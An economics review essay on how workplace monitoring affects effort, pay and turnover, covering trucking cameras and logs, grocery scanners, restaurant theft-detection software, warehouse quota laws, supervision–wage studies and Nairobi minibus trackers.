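An electronic log shows when a truck was moving, but not whether the driver was looking at the road. Many fleets now use AI cameras to check this. One lens usually faces the road and another may face the driver. Software flags phone use, drowsiness or tailgating as it happens. A trip recorder could register that a driver braked hard, but a manager had to guess why. A camera can show the reason, such as another car cutting in.

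If drivers respond to electronic logs by speeding and tailgating, cameras should reduce the problem, because they would record those offences too. Drivers could still save time by skimping on things the camera misses, such as checking the brakes before setting off. The software also has to classify drivers' behaviour accurately, because a driver who gets a warning for glancing at a mirror has less reason to take the next warning seriously, or to stay with the carrier.

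This prediction comes from theory, and the record of electronic logs shows why it needs testing. Before-and-after figures from companies that sell cameras aren't enough, because a fleet that buys cameras may also start coaching its drivers or dismissing the worst ones. A convincing test would need a comparison group, such as similar fleets that had not yet installed cameras, and would have to count crashes as well as the behaviour that the software flags.

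### What happened to drivers' pay

The studies of on-board computers and electronic logs measured ownership, mileage, fuel, violations and crashes, but not pay. The Census surveys that economists relied on collected data on trucks but not on drivers' earnings. The trucking evidence therefore can't confirm or reject the main prediction of the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, that better detection lowers the wage premium.

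Hubbard's 2000 study suggests, based on where carriers adopted on-board computers, that this kind of technology will raise the productivity and pay of workers whose performance is hard to judge. This prediction also matches the linear contract model, in which better measurement can raise pay without making workers better off.

Better dispatching could have raised pay more directly. If a driver earned a fixed rate per loaded mile, 12.7 percent more loaded miles would bring 12.7 percent more pay for the same time on the road. A driver paid for every mile, loaded or empty, would gain only when the system cut waiting time. Carriers could also have lowered the rate per mile, and competition could have forced them to pass the savings on to shippers. The mileage data don't show how the $16 billion was divided.

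The logging mandate probably had opposing effects on pay. The driver who went from 750 to 660 miles a day would lose 12 percent of the day's earnings if the rate per mile stayed the same. But if many drivers cut their hours at once, trucking capacity falls, and freight rates and pay per mile should rise. Drivers who had always obeyed the limits would then gain, since their competitors could no longer undercut them by working longer.

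Drivers' pay fell relative to other workers' after Congress deregulated interstate trucking in 1980. New, mostly non-union carriers entered the market, and the Teamsters union lost much of its power over wages. On-board computers can't explain the early part of that decline, because almost no trucks had them in 1987. The computers then spread while competition and the loss of union power were still affecting wages, so comparing pay before and after they spread would mix the effects of all three.

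The shift from owner-operators to company drivers further complicates the comparison. Owner-operators pay for their truck, fuel and repairs out of their income, so a driver who becomes an employee may gross less and still be no worse off. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need drivers' net earnings on similar hauls with and without the devices, or an experiment like one that fitted trackers to Kenyan minibuses.

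## What have scanners and till software done in shops, restaurants and warehouses?

Shops could record how fast their staff worked long before trucking companies could record how their drivers drove. American grocery stores began installing barcode scanners in the early 1970s. Each scan records the item, the time and the cashier, so the store can use it to bill the customer, update the stock count and track the cashier's speed. Because scanners also speed up checkout and improve stock records, a store's results may improve after it installs them for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

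### Scanners and grocery prices

Before scanners, staff put a price sticker on every item and cashiers keyed in the prices. According to Levy's *Discussion of "Change at the Checkout"* (2014), a supermarket carries 25,000 to 35,000 products and about 15 percent of prices change each week. At that rate, staff would have had to relabel roughly 4,000 to 5,000 products a week. With scanners, a store can instead change the price in its computer and on the shelf. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (2012), the economist Emek Basker found that scanners lowered stores' labour costs.

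Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, tested whether scanners lowered prices for shoppers, using quarterly average prices in American cities for 15 grocery products, such as produce, dairy and meat. Only 10 percent of US food stores had scanners by 1984, so Basker could compare price changes where stores adopted them early with price changes where stores adopted them later. Three non-grocery products served as a control. Scanners cut grocery prices by at least 1.4 percent in their first decade.

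Prices fell more in states that put fewer restrictions on the other changes scanners made possible. Some states, for example, still required a price on every item, so stores there saved less labour. This supports the labour-saving explanation over one based on monitoring, because this rule doesn't affect what managers can learn about cashiers. A 2013 draft by Basker also credits the better information that scanners gave stores.

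Levy doubts some of the price data. Collectors recorded the cheapest version of most products, which could be a different item from one quarter to the next. Stores without scanners may also have cut prices to keep their customers, in which case part of the 1.4 percent came from lower profits at those stores rather than from lower costs.

### Cashiers who can see each other

Thirty years later, at least one national supermarket chain had still never used its scanner data to judge cashiers, mainly because of the computing involved. Mas and Moretti (2006) report this in a footnote to *Peers at Work*, their study of two years of scanner records from six of the chain's stores in the western United States. Managers could see how long the queues were, but not exactly which cashiers were slow.

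The cashiers belonged to a union and earned a fixed hourly wage. Customers usually join the shortest queue, so a slow cashier leaves more work for the others. Cashiers might therefore ease off when a fast colleague starts a shift, which economists call *free-riding*, or they might speed up to avoid looking lazy.

Mas and Moretti measured the speed of 370 cashiers in items scanned per second, over ten-minute periods. They first estimated how fast each cashier normally worked, allowing for the time of day, the till and who else was on shift. The fastest tenth were at least 21 percent faster than the slowest tenth. As colleagues came and went during the day, a cashier worked about 1.7 percent faster when the average normal speed of the other cashiers rose by 10 percent.

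Mas and Moretti found no sign that faster cashiers simply started work when the store was getting busy and everyone was speeding up. The mix of colleagues ten minutes later had no effect on a cashier's current speed, and fast cashiers were no more likely than slow ones to start work as sales rose. Cashiers picked their own shifts, with seniority settling any conflict, so managers didn't choose who worked when.

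The layout of the tills shows that cashiers sped up because colleagues could see them, not because enthusiasm was contagious. Each cashier faces some of the other tills and has their back to the rest. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague was behind them and could see them, but not when one was in front. They did free-ride, but only when nobody nearby could easily notice. A new colleague behind a cashier, whatever that colleague's speed, raised the cashier's speed by about 4 percent, while a new colleague in front lowered it by about 3 percent.

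Colleagues had a larger effect on a cashier's speed when they worked closer behind, and none when they rarely shared a shift with the cashier. Working with colleagues who were 10 percent faster raised slower cashiers' speed by 2.6 percent and above-average cashiers' speed by 0.5 percent. The published version, Mas and Moretti (2009), also concludes that social pressure explains the effect. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports that the study covered 394 cashiers and that a single very fast cashier raised the whole group's speed by 1 percent.

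Being watched therefore made these cashiers work faster, with no change in pay and no manager looking at the data. But the watchers were colleagues who had to pick up the slack and would see the cashier again. Software that scores cashiers from a distance might not create the same pressure. Mas and Moretti also measured only speed, so cashiers could have made more mistakes or been less friendly when they hurried.

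### Software that looks for theft

Restaurant Guard, an add-on that the technology company NCR sold for its restaurant tills, used till records to look for signs that individual waiters and bartenders were stealing. In the most common trick, a customer pays for an iced tea and leaves. The server moves that tea in the computer to the bill of a new customer who has also ordered one, reprints the first bill without it, and pockets the difference. The till then shows only one of the two teas sold. Servers can also steal by cancelling a sale or marking it as free after the customer has paid.

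*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants, from five chains in 38 states, that installed NCR's theft-detection software between 2010 and 2012. Managers received a weekly report naming the servers it had flagged. NCR designed the software to miss some thefts rather than risk accusing honest staff, so it flagged only $108 in thefts a week at the average restaurant. Managers believed the true losses were much larger.

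NCR installed the software in an order that depended on its installation team's schedule, not on how much theft a restaurant had, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. NCR also ran the software on old records, which gave the researchers theft figures for the period before managers saw any.

| Per restaurant per week | Average | Change after installation |
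|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft | $108 | −$24 (22%) |
| Total sales | $43,697 | +$2,975 (7%) |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | +$927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of card sales | 14.8% | +0.3 percentage points |

Sales rose by more than 100 times as much as flagged theft fell. Pierce and colleagues explain this with Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitasking theory. American servers usually get a low fixed wage plus tips, so a server who can no longer steal can make up the lost income by selling more drinks and giving better service. The electronic logs in trucking also shifted effort toward other ways of earning, but drivers apparently made up for lost hours by speeding.

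Most of the change came from staff who stayed. When Pierce and colleagues compared the same servers before and after installation, they found that theft fell by 5 or 6 cents an hour and sales rose by about $2 an hour. Most managers seem to have announced the software or let staff find out about it, and few seem to have fired anyone. Training new servers is expensive, and the reports implicated too many people to replace.

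Overall staff turnover hardly changed. Servers whom the software had flagged for theft before installation became more likely to leave, and the others less likely. The flagged servers were no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that they left by choice, because theft had been part of what made the job worth having. Servers with no flagged theft worked about 2.25 more hours a week, perhaps because managers gave them more shifts. The results on leaving are less certain than the others because they vary with the statistical model.

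Extra effort probably explains only part of the rise in sales. The average restaurant had about 15 servers in a given week, and staff averaged 22 hours each, which implies sales of roughly $130 per server-hour. A $2 increase is less than 2 percent of that, so most of the 7 percent rise in total sales must have come from other sources, such as servers working longer hours. Some of the increase may also be sales that servers used to hide. Drinks were the main target of theft, and drink sales rose most, which is as consistent with less theft as with harder selling. The higher tip rate is better evidence of improved service.

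Weekly flagged theft was $7 lower in the first month and $48 lower in the third, but the gain in total sales shrank. If servers were working harder to replace stolen income, the sales gain should have grown too. However, some restaurants had no data for the third month, so the later figures come from a different group.

The restaurants began receiving weekly productivity rankings of their servers at the same time. Bartenders weren't in the rankings but improved by similar amounts, so the rankings probably weren't the main cause. Managers may also have had more time for service and food once they no longer had to look for theft themselves. In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also consider whether honest staff found the new system fairer and whether servers felt managers were watching them more closely in general. The data would not show whether servers switched to taking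 food and drink from the storeroom.

### Rates and idle time in warehouses

Many warehouse workers carry a scanner that tells them which item to fetch next. They scan each item as they pick it up, so the company gets a record of what each person handled and when. Software can use this record to calculate a *rate* of items per hour worked and to measure idle time by adding up the long gaps between scans.

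Suppose a worker scans 900 items in nine working hours, or 100 an hour. The software counts any gap longer than five minutes as idle time. That day, a forklift blocked the aisle for 20 minutes, and the worker spent eight minutes going to the toilet. The software records 28 minutes of idle time but not the reasons for it. The same minutes count against the worker twice, because they also lower the scan rate, which would otherwise have been about 105 an hour.

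An employer can also rank workers instead of setting a fixed target. If the slowest tenth get a warning each week, some workers will be warned however fast everyone works. A worker who speeds up to avoid a warning makes it harder for the others to avoid one.

Lawmakers have worried mostly about injuries. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas* (2026) describes a new Connecticut law as an effort to prevent back, joint and other musculoskeletal injuries at Amazon and other large employers. Lifting safely takes time, and a scanner records how many items a worker lifts but not how, so multitasking theory predicts that a high quota will lead workers to lift less safely. The state's main business association, CBIA, says in *Connecticut Adopts Warehouse Quota Law* (2026) that warehouse workers have the highest injury rates in the state. That doesn't show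 that quotas cause the injuries, because people who lift boxes all day would get hurt at a moderate pace too. To find out, researchers would need to compare injury records from similar warehouses that did and didn't raise their quotas.

### Laws that make employers disclose quotas

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021. *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by the employment law firm Littler, explains that the law requires employers to tell workers in advance about any quota and to notify them of any punishment for missing one. According to Littler, similar laws took effect in New York and Minnesota in 2023, Washington in 2024 and Oregon at the start of 2025. Connecticut's governor signed one in March 2026. Rhode Island followed, and 94HJY's *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) reports that employers there must describe workers'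 daily tasks and quotas in writing. Seven states had passed such laws by July 2026.

Connecticut's law, one of the broadest, covers warehouse employers with at least 250 workers at one site or 1,000 across the state. Drivers who travel to and from the warehouse don't count, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A quota can be any standard for speed, number of tasks, use of time or rank among colleagues, even if nobody is punished for missing it, according to *Connecticut Requires Productivity Quota Disclosure for Warehouse Employees* in Today's General Counsel. Employers had to start giving workers written notice of their quotas on August 1, 2026. They must also keep records of work speed for three years, and a violation can cost them up to $3,000.

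Connecticut warehouse workers can ask for their own speed data and for combined figures on similar employees at the same site, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Limits Production Quotas for Warehouse Workers*. Workers and the state attorney general can both sue. A worker warned for being slow could use the combined figures to check whether colleagues were faster.

Requiring employers to disclose quotas doesn't limit how high the quotas can be. But a worker who knows the quota can turn the job down for a better one, so these laws should help workers most where other employers are hiring. CBIA says that Connecticut's law also lets workers challenge "unreasonable" standards that may cause injuries. How much this limits quotas will depend on what courts consider unreasonable.

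### Who kept the gains

Grocery shoppers clearly gained from scanners. Basker estimates the benefit to consumers at $7.2 billion, and Levy thinks it was probably higher because shoppers also got shorter queues, fewer errors and itemised receipts. Price data can't show how stores and their staff divided the rest of the savings. Lower labour costs could mean fewer hours of work, lower pay per hour or both.

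Mas and Moretti calculated that the supermarket chain could sell the same amount with about 124,000 fewer hours of work a year, saving about $2.5 million, if it always put fast and slow cashiers on shift together. But cashiers would lose the freedom to choose their shifts, a benefit that doesn't appear in their pay. When the researchers described the idea to an executive, the executive immediately replied that wages might have to rise. Cashiers who sped up when colleagues could see them got no extra pay for it.

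Drinks have profit margins of at least 60 percent, so the extra drink sales were worth at least $556 a week to the owner of the average restaurant. A typical restaurant of this kind has an operating profit of 3.5 percent of sales, or about $1,530 a week, so the extra sales would raise profits by more than a third before the cost of the software. If servers used to hide some of these sales, that part of the owners' gain came from the servers.

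Honest servers probably gained too. With $2 more in sales an hour and a slightly higher tip rate, a server would earn 60 or 70 cents more an hour in tips, before sharing them with kitchen and bar staff. This assumes that cash customers tip as well as card customers, which can't be checked in the data. Servers who used to steal lost that income, and the 5 or 6 cents an hour in flagged theft understates their loss. Pierce and colleagues tracked tips but not whether restaurants later changed the fixed part of servers' pay.

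It is still unknown how the gains are divided in warehouses. Finding out would take pay, work speed and injury records for the same workers from before and after a company tightened its quotas. Large employers in Connecticut must now keep the speed records, but only workers and the state have a right to see them.

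## Do workers earn less when they are watched more closely?

Researchers who studied trucks, tills and scanners measured output far more often than pay, but other economists have focused on pay. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, high wages and close supervision are *substitutes*, because an employer can deter shirking with more of one and less of the other. Employers who supervise closely should therefore pay less, other things equal. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this prediction by comparing wages at employers with many supervisors per worker and employers with few.

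Skilled workers often earn more and need less supervision, so supervision can seem to lower pay even when it has no effect. Pay can also change supervision. If one hospital has to pay its nurses 10 percent more than other hospitals do, while head nurses cost the same everywhere, it saves money by using fewer nurses and more head nurses. *The Structure of Supervision and Pay in Hospitals* (Groshen and Krueger, 1989) makes this point with a simple production model, in which the number of head nurses per nurse rises by the same 10 percent. A researcher would then find high pay and close supervision together, the opposite of the prediction that closer supervision lowers pay. The same thing would happen if workers disliked being watched and demanded extra pay for it.

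The predicted wage difference between firms is also small, less than 5 percent in the earlier example, because most of the effect of better monitoring appears only when all firms improve their monitoring at once.

### Electronics plants and hospitals

Leonard (1987), in *Carrots and Sticks*, ran one of the first such tests on individual plants, using a 1982 pay survey of more than 200 high-technology plants in one American state. Leonard picked six of the survey's 290 narrowly defined jobs, choosing ones where it was clear who supervised whom and where shirking might be costly and hard to spot. In five of the six, the highest-paying plant paid more than twice as much as the lowest-paying one, but Leonard found no sign that plants with more supervisors paid less.

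Groshen and Krueger thought this method was likely to miss a trade-off between supervision and pay, because the plants chose their own number of supervisors. They studied hospitals instead, where regulations also affected that number. Georgia, for example, required at least one supervisory nurse for every 40 patients. Their data came from a 1985 federal survey of 300 hospitals in ten metropolitan areas. The survey didn't name the areas, so they couldn't look up the local rules. Instead they used only the differences in supervision between areas, assumed that local rules had caused them, and adjusted for how well each area paid in general.

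The table converts both studies' estimates to the same scale. The percentages for Leonard's plants are approximate, because they use each job's average wage.

| Job | Study | Change in pay with one more supervisor per ten workers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | Leonard | +1.8% | ±1.5 |
| Machinists | Leonard | +4.2% | ±4.6 |
| Testers | Leonard | +0.8% | ±6.8 |
| Order clerks | Leonard | +1.1% | ±2.3 |
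| Maintenance workers | Leonard | −1.5% | ±2.7 |
| Field service workers | Leonard | −1.0% | ±3.2 |
| Nurses | Groshen and Krueger | −8.7% | ±4.3 |
| Hospital food workers | Groshen and Krueger | −1.2% | ±3.2 |
| Radiographers | Groshen and Krueger | +0.5% | ±2.1 |
| Physical therapists | Groshen and Krueger | +1.1% | ±1.4 |

Only two of the ten estimates are clearly different from zero, and they have opposite signs. Assemblers earned slightly more where there were more supervisors, and nurses earned a good deal less. Some of the samples are tiny. Leonard's estimate for machinists adjusts for industry and location using data from only 19 plants.

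The result for nurses deserves the most weight because their supervision was the most strongly regulated. Each supervisor oversaw 6.5 nurses on average. Groshen and Krueger calculate that a second supervisor for a group that size would be associated with 13.3 percent lower pay, saving the hospital $10.53 an hour. A nurse supervisor earned $15.39 an hour, so the savings would cover about two thirds of the cost. Groshen and Krueger suggest that the rules made hospitals hire more supervisors than they wanted.

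There are reasons to be careful with this estimate. For the other three jobs, location failed a statistical check of whether it is a fair stand-in for regulation, and for nurses it passed only narrowly. The estimate for privately owned hospitals alone is more than twice as large. It implies that, at average pay and staffing, a second supervisor would save about $25 an hour, well above what the supervisor cost. If that were true, private hospitals would surely have hired more supervisors.

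Groshen and Krueger also couldn't tell whether a given nurse earned less under closer supervision or whether hospitals with closer supervision hired less skilled nurses. Cheap monitoring could lead to either, but only the first would cut a nurse's pay. The second would open jobs to people whom employers had previously thought needed too much watching.

### Fast food, and the tests that disagree

Fast-food chains allow another comparison, because the same brand often has both franchised and company-owned outlets. A *franchisee* owns an outlet and keeps its profit, so has a stronger reason to monitor staff than the manager of a company-owned outlet does. Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, found that company-owned outlets paid assistant and shift managers 9 percent more than franchisees did, and full-time crew 2 percent more. Pay also rose faster with time in the job at company-owned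 outlets, which fits the idea that deferred pay is a substitute for monitoring.

The gaps are in the predicted direction and about the size the model allows. But the outlets may have differed in other ways. Many chains also barred franchisees from hiring each other's workers, which can hold down pay even without closer monitoring.

Two other well-known tests had different results. Derek Neal examined in 1993 whether differences in supervision could explain why some industries pay similar workers much more than others, and found little evidence that they could. These pay differences are large and long-standing. Leonard cites a finding that in Boston in 1951, the best-paying industry paid truck drivers 1.88 times as much as the worst-paying one. In 1995, James Rebitzer found that more closely supervised contract workers in petrochemical plants earned less. As with the nurses, it is hard to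 rule out that they were less experienced in ways the data missed.

The evidence on nurses, fast-food workers and petrochemical contractors supports a trade-off between supervision and pay, while the evidence from Leonard's plants, Neal's industries and the other hospital jobs does not. I read this as weak support for a modest effect in some jobs. It does not show that supervision explains most of the difference in pay between employers.

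Employers might also pay a premium for reasons that better monitoring wouldn't remove, such as keeping staff. Leonard tested this too, and found that an extra dollar an hour was associated with a drop of 3.6 percentage points in the share of workers who left within half a year. Leonard calculated that the raise would pay for itself only if each departure cost the plant $57,777. But that calculation compares a full year of higher pay with half a year of departures, so the correct figure is about $28,900. That is still nearly twice what these workers earned in a year, and few departures can have cost that much.

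### Extra inspections in a car plant

An experiment avoids most of these problems because it assigns monitoring at random. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, ran one at an electric car maker in China, using human inspectors rather than software. They randomly chose 40 percent of 79 work stations to receive one extra inspection a week for six weeks. During the inspection, the inspector stood at the station and rated each worker on a form. All stations kept getting their ordinary visits, about 11 a week.

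Managers' ratings of the workers rose by 3.1 points from an average of 81.3, mostly because of higher scores for quality and safety. Hours and monthly earnings didn't change, but workers at the inspected stations were 12.5 percent less likely to still be at the firm at the end of the year. Recruiting and training their replacements cost the firm more than it gained from the better work.

Cai and colleagues also randomly gave some new hires a bonus of 1,600 yuan, close to half a month's pay. These workers put in more hours and stayed longer, but their ratings did not improve. Part of the reason they stayed longer must be that anyone who quit before the end of December had to pay the bonus back. Combining the bonus with extra inspections had no effect beyond what the two had separately. Because the bonus increased hours and retention while inspections made workers more careful, the two were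 not substitutes at this plant.

The experiment can't show whether firms would cut pay, because new workers earned a standard hourly wage for their first few months. It does show one way closer monitoring could raise pay, since a firm that loses workers as a result may eventually have to pay more to keep them.

### The daily target in Nairobi

Only one of these experiments, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), let employers change the terms of workers' contracts. It took place among *matatus*, the privately owned minibuses that carry most commuters in Nairobi, Kenya. An earlier working paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), describes the contract and the estimates in detail.

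A matatu owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target, about $31 in this sample. The driver collects the fares, hands over the target in the evening and keeps whatever is left after costs such as fuel. If the fares fall short, the driver is supposed to hand over everything, but in practice keeps a little back. A driver who hands over too little may not get the bus the next day. At the start of the study, drivers collected about $77 a day, gave the owner $26 and kept about $9.60.

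Owners use this arrangement because they can't see how many passengers paid, and most drivers are too poor to rent the bus in advance. It works only if the driver values the job, which Kelley and colleagues estimate was worth $442 more to a driver than the alternatives. To keep drivers from pocketing fares, the owner must make each missing dollar raise the chance of being fired by at least about 0.23 percentage points, or a bit over 2 points for a $10 shortfall. If the job were worth less, the owner would have to fire drivers more often to get them to hand over the fares.

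The contract gives the driver a good reason to work hard but none to look after the bus, because the owner pays for repairs. Drivers leave their licensed routes to avoid traffic jams, often taking rough roads that damage shock absorbers and axles, and the owner also pays the fines.

Kelley and colleagues fitted trackers to 255 matatus, each from a different owner who had only one. They randomly chose 126 owners to see the data for six months through a phone app. The app showed where the bus was, how far it had gone, how long the engine had run and when the driver had braked hard or sped. It didn't show the number of passengers. All drivers knew about the tracker, but the researchers didn't tell them whether their owner could see the data. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from what the owners did with the data.

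### What the owners did with the data

About 70 percent of these owners opened the app weekly and half opened it daily. They reported that checking on the driver had become much easier. Their drivers worked longer and stuck closer to the licensed route. In the working paper, the effects grow over the six months.

| Per day | Owners without the data | Change for owners with the data |
|---|---|---|
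| Hours the bus ran | about 15 | +1.5 by the sixth month |
| Repair costs | about $5 | −$2 by the sixth month |
| Target | $30.12 | −$1.13 (±1.7) |
| Owner's profit | $23.25 | +$3.62 (±3.9) |
| Pay of driver and fare collector together | $19.94 | +$0.23 (±0.7) |

Fares hardly changed. Lower repair bills made up a little over half of the owners' gain, and drivers may have added to the rest by handing over more of the fares they collected. Owners recovered the $125 cost of a tracker in under three months. By the end, owners with the data had about 0.13 more vehicles than the others, on an average of 1.2. The 2024 article calls the evidence on expansion suggestive, which is about right given its margin of error.

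The figures for the last months are the most favourable. Kelley and colleagues had planned to average all six months, but switched to monthly estimates because the average hid the gradual build-up. That is reasonable, but the sixth month is best treated as the high end. The drop in the target is also too small to distinguish from zero in the working paper. UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* puts it at about 5 percent in the published version.

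Monitoring did not make passengers safer. Kelley reports in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth* that speeding and hard braking didn't change, although owners could see both. Owners lose money when drivers take bumpy shortcuts, but usually not when they speed. When the researchers paid some drivers up to $6 a day to drive safely, speeding alerts fell by a third.

An owner with a tracker can ask for less money in return for careful driving, and check that the driver is careful. Before the trackers, an owner might have liked to offer this deal, but the driver could accept the lower target and then take the shortcuts anyway. Suppose careful driving saves the owner $2 a day in repairs and costs the driver $1 a day in lost time and extra hours. If the owner lowers the target by $1.50, both are 50 cents a day better off.

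Monitoring also made it harder for drivers to hide fares, since an owner who knows how far the bus went can guess what it earned. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2019), an earlier draft, found that drivers hid about $1 a day less. The lower target partly made up for the drivers' loss.

### Did the drivers come out ahead?

The example shows only that drivers could gain. According to UC Santa Cruz, monitored drivers earned the same as the others but spent about 10 percent more time on the road, so their hourly pay was roughly 9 percent lower. Kelley's summary of the earlier draft says that hourly pay stayed the same. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the later one, from UC Santa Cruz, fits the working paper's numbers better.

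Kelley and colleagues fitted their model of the contract to the data to put a value on the extra work. They estimate that the burden of a day's driving rose from $4.99 to $6.08. The job became worth $31, or 7 percent, less to the driver, equivalent to losing about 31 cents a day, while the owner gained $41. The combined gain of $10 has a margin of error of about $45 in either direction, so it could easily be a loss.

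The answer depends heavily on how tiring the new way of driving was. In the model, drivers gain if the burden rises by less than about 10 percent, and drivers and owners together lose if it rises by more than 25 percent. The estimate is 22 percent, which implies that drivers lose but the two groups together gain. When Kelley and colleagues fitted the model to pay and profits as well as to the target, drivers gained, but only because the burden of driving appeared to fall by 9 percent. They think this unlikely for people who were already working 14-hour days, and I agree.

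Drivers seemed to like the trackers. In a text-message survey six months after the study, 96 percent of those who replied preferred driving with one, a quarter said it had improved their relationship with the owner, and 3 percent said it had made things worse. Four in ten drivers didn't reply, and some of the others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, an honest driver whose owner suspects theft and reckless driving benefits from being able to prove otherwise, and the model doesn't include this benefit.

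The efficiency-wage models predict a bigger loss for workers than this, because in those models monitoring removes the employer's only reason to pay a premium. Nairobi's owners still couldn't see the fares, so they had to make the job worth keeping or the driver would pocket the cash. Software that counted passengers, or a payment card that logged every fare, would remove this reason to pay drivers well. Drivers told the researchers they were more comfortable with trackers than with systems that would reveal their takings.

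The experiment's small size also protected drivers. Nairobi has roughly 15,000 matatus, and only 126 owners had the tracking data. A driver who disliked the new terms could look for a bus whose owner didn't have it. If every owner had a tracker, drivers would lose that alternative, and owners might have less reason to share the savings. Kelley and colleagues warn that their results could change if the devices spread.

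### From inspectors and trackers to AI

Neither experiment used AI to judge anyone's work. Kala and Lyons (2025) come closer in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*. They randomly assigned digital surveillance in an online labour market, but their main results concern performance, not pay. Jiang and colleagues linked exposure to AI surveillance with longer hours but did not report what happened to pay.

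None of this evidence directly shows whether AI monitoring lowers wages. Predictions that AI scoring will cut pay rely on the theory and on older comparisons of how many supervisors employers had, and those disagree. Near-free monitoring would be a much bigger change than one more inspection a week or one more head nurse on a ward, so even a reliable estimate from these settings might not apply to it.

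## When does closer monitoring fail to improve work?

Most of the economic models so far assume that workers try at least as hard when their employer can see more. Psychologists have tested this many times and find that, on average, electronic monitoring does not improve performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of office staff, call-centre agents, police officers and laboratory volunteers. The published version, from 2022, covers 94 samples and about 23,000 people. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

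Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found the same correlations for performance and stress in 70 samples. They also found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, meaning things that harm the employer. The two teams drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would give. König (2024), in the wider review *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, also judges the overall effect on performance to be neutral.

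The correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, the average monitored worker would be more stressed than about 59 percent of unmonitored workers. But the employer gets no extra output, and stress may push people to leave, as some workers did after extra inspections in *Money or Monitoring*. Ravid told Scientific American that every kind of monitoring tended to raise stress, although workers who knew how their employer would use the data thought the monitoring was fairer and were more satisfied.

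An average effect near zero could mean that monitoring rarely matters, or that it helps in some places and does harm in others. König thinks workers often speed up briefly and then get used to being watched. That is plausible where employers do not act on the data. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, detection raises effort only because the employer fires workers caught shirking.

An experiment in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* supports this. Students were hired to identify euro coins, and monitoring improved the quality of their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Whatever the penalties, monitoring greatly reduced the students' punctuality, which was not monitored. About 10 percent of the students stole, with or without monitoring. The drop in punctuality resembles the speeding that followed the introduction of electronic logs in trucking.

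### Control as a sign of distrust

Monitoring can also backfire because of what workers think it implies about them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game in which a "principal" stands for the employer and an "agent" for the worker. The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. The principal receives two points for each point given up, so giving up points represents effort. Before the agent decides, the principal can set a minimum or let the agent give up any amount.

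Imposing a low minimum did not benefit the principal. If agents were purely selfish, any minimum should have helped, because they would give nothing without one and exactly the minimum with one.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Many agents who would have given more than the minimum gave less when the principal imposed one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 still benefited the principal, because the extra amount it forced selfish agents to give outweighed the loss from the generous ones.

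Later experiments make the effect look smaller. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, using 364 students. Its results largely conflict with the original, and the hidden costs it found were mostly small. Kessler and Leider found in 2012 that a minimum often does no harm when both sides have agreed to it. The game also involves no monitoring, since the principal only restricts what the agent can do. It shows that control can offend people, but it doesn't measure how much output an employer would lose by installing monitoring software.

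In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software and got no explanation, according to Scientific American. It did not fall when they were told that the freedom was a reward for their good work. Monitoring was therefore sustaining some effort even among the best workers, but praise sustained it equally well.

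### Faster methods that workers hide

Workers may also have something useful to hide. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a Chinese mobile phone factory with 14,000 workers. Its managers had designed the floor so that they could see every production line. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary operators for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

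Other operators taught the students two ways to do the job, the official one and a quicker one for when no manager was near. For example, the official way to put barcode stickers on chip covers was one at a time with both hands, but operators lined the stickers up and applied them with one hand, which a student judged to be at least four times as fast. Lines also put extra people at busy stations and sent them away when visitors came. Operators could recognise managers from far off by the colour of their hats, and output fell wherever the managers went.

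The operators earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid their methods because explaining them took time and could get the operators into trouble. A training coordinator who had once worked on the lines said operators lacked the data managers wanted as proof. Keeping quiet about a good method can also protect a worker's bargaining power, but these operators talked mostly about avoiding hassle.

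In a five-month experiment, Bernstein hung curtains around a few of the lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15 percent. Operators inside the curtain could still see each other, and managers still had each line's output and quality figures, but they could no longer watch how people worked. An AI camera that compared each movement with the official procedure would take away this privacy and flag any faster method that departed from the procedure as a violation. The result is less relevant to software that scores finished work.

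### Drivers who worked hard without a tracker

In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau (2017) offered Liberian trucking firms free GPS trackers for randomly chosen trucks. The sample had 62 firms and 152 trucks. Rain and dirt roads make journey times there unpredictable, so a manager can't tell a long break from a truck stuck in the mud. Trackers raised drivers' average speed by 58 percent, or about 14 kilometres an hour, partly because drivers took shorter breaks. Accidents and repair costs did not rise. The speeds come from interviews, because only some trucks had trackers, but drivers and managers gave similar answers.
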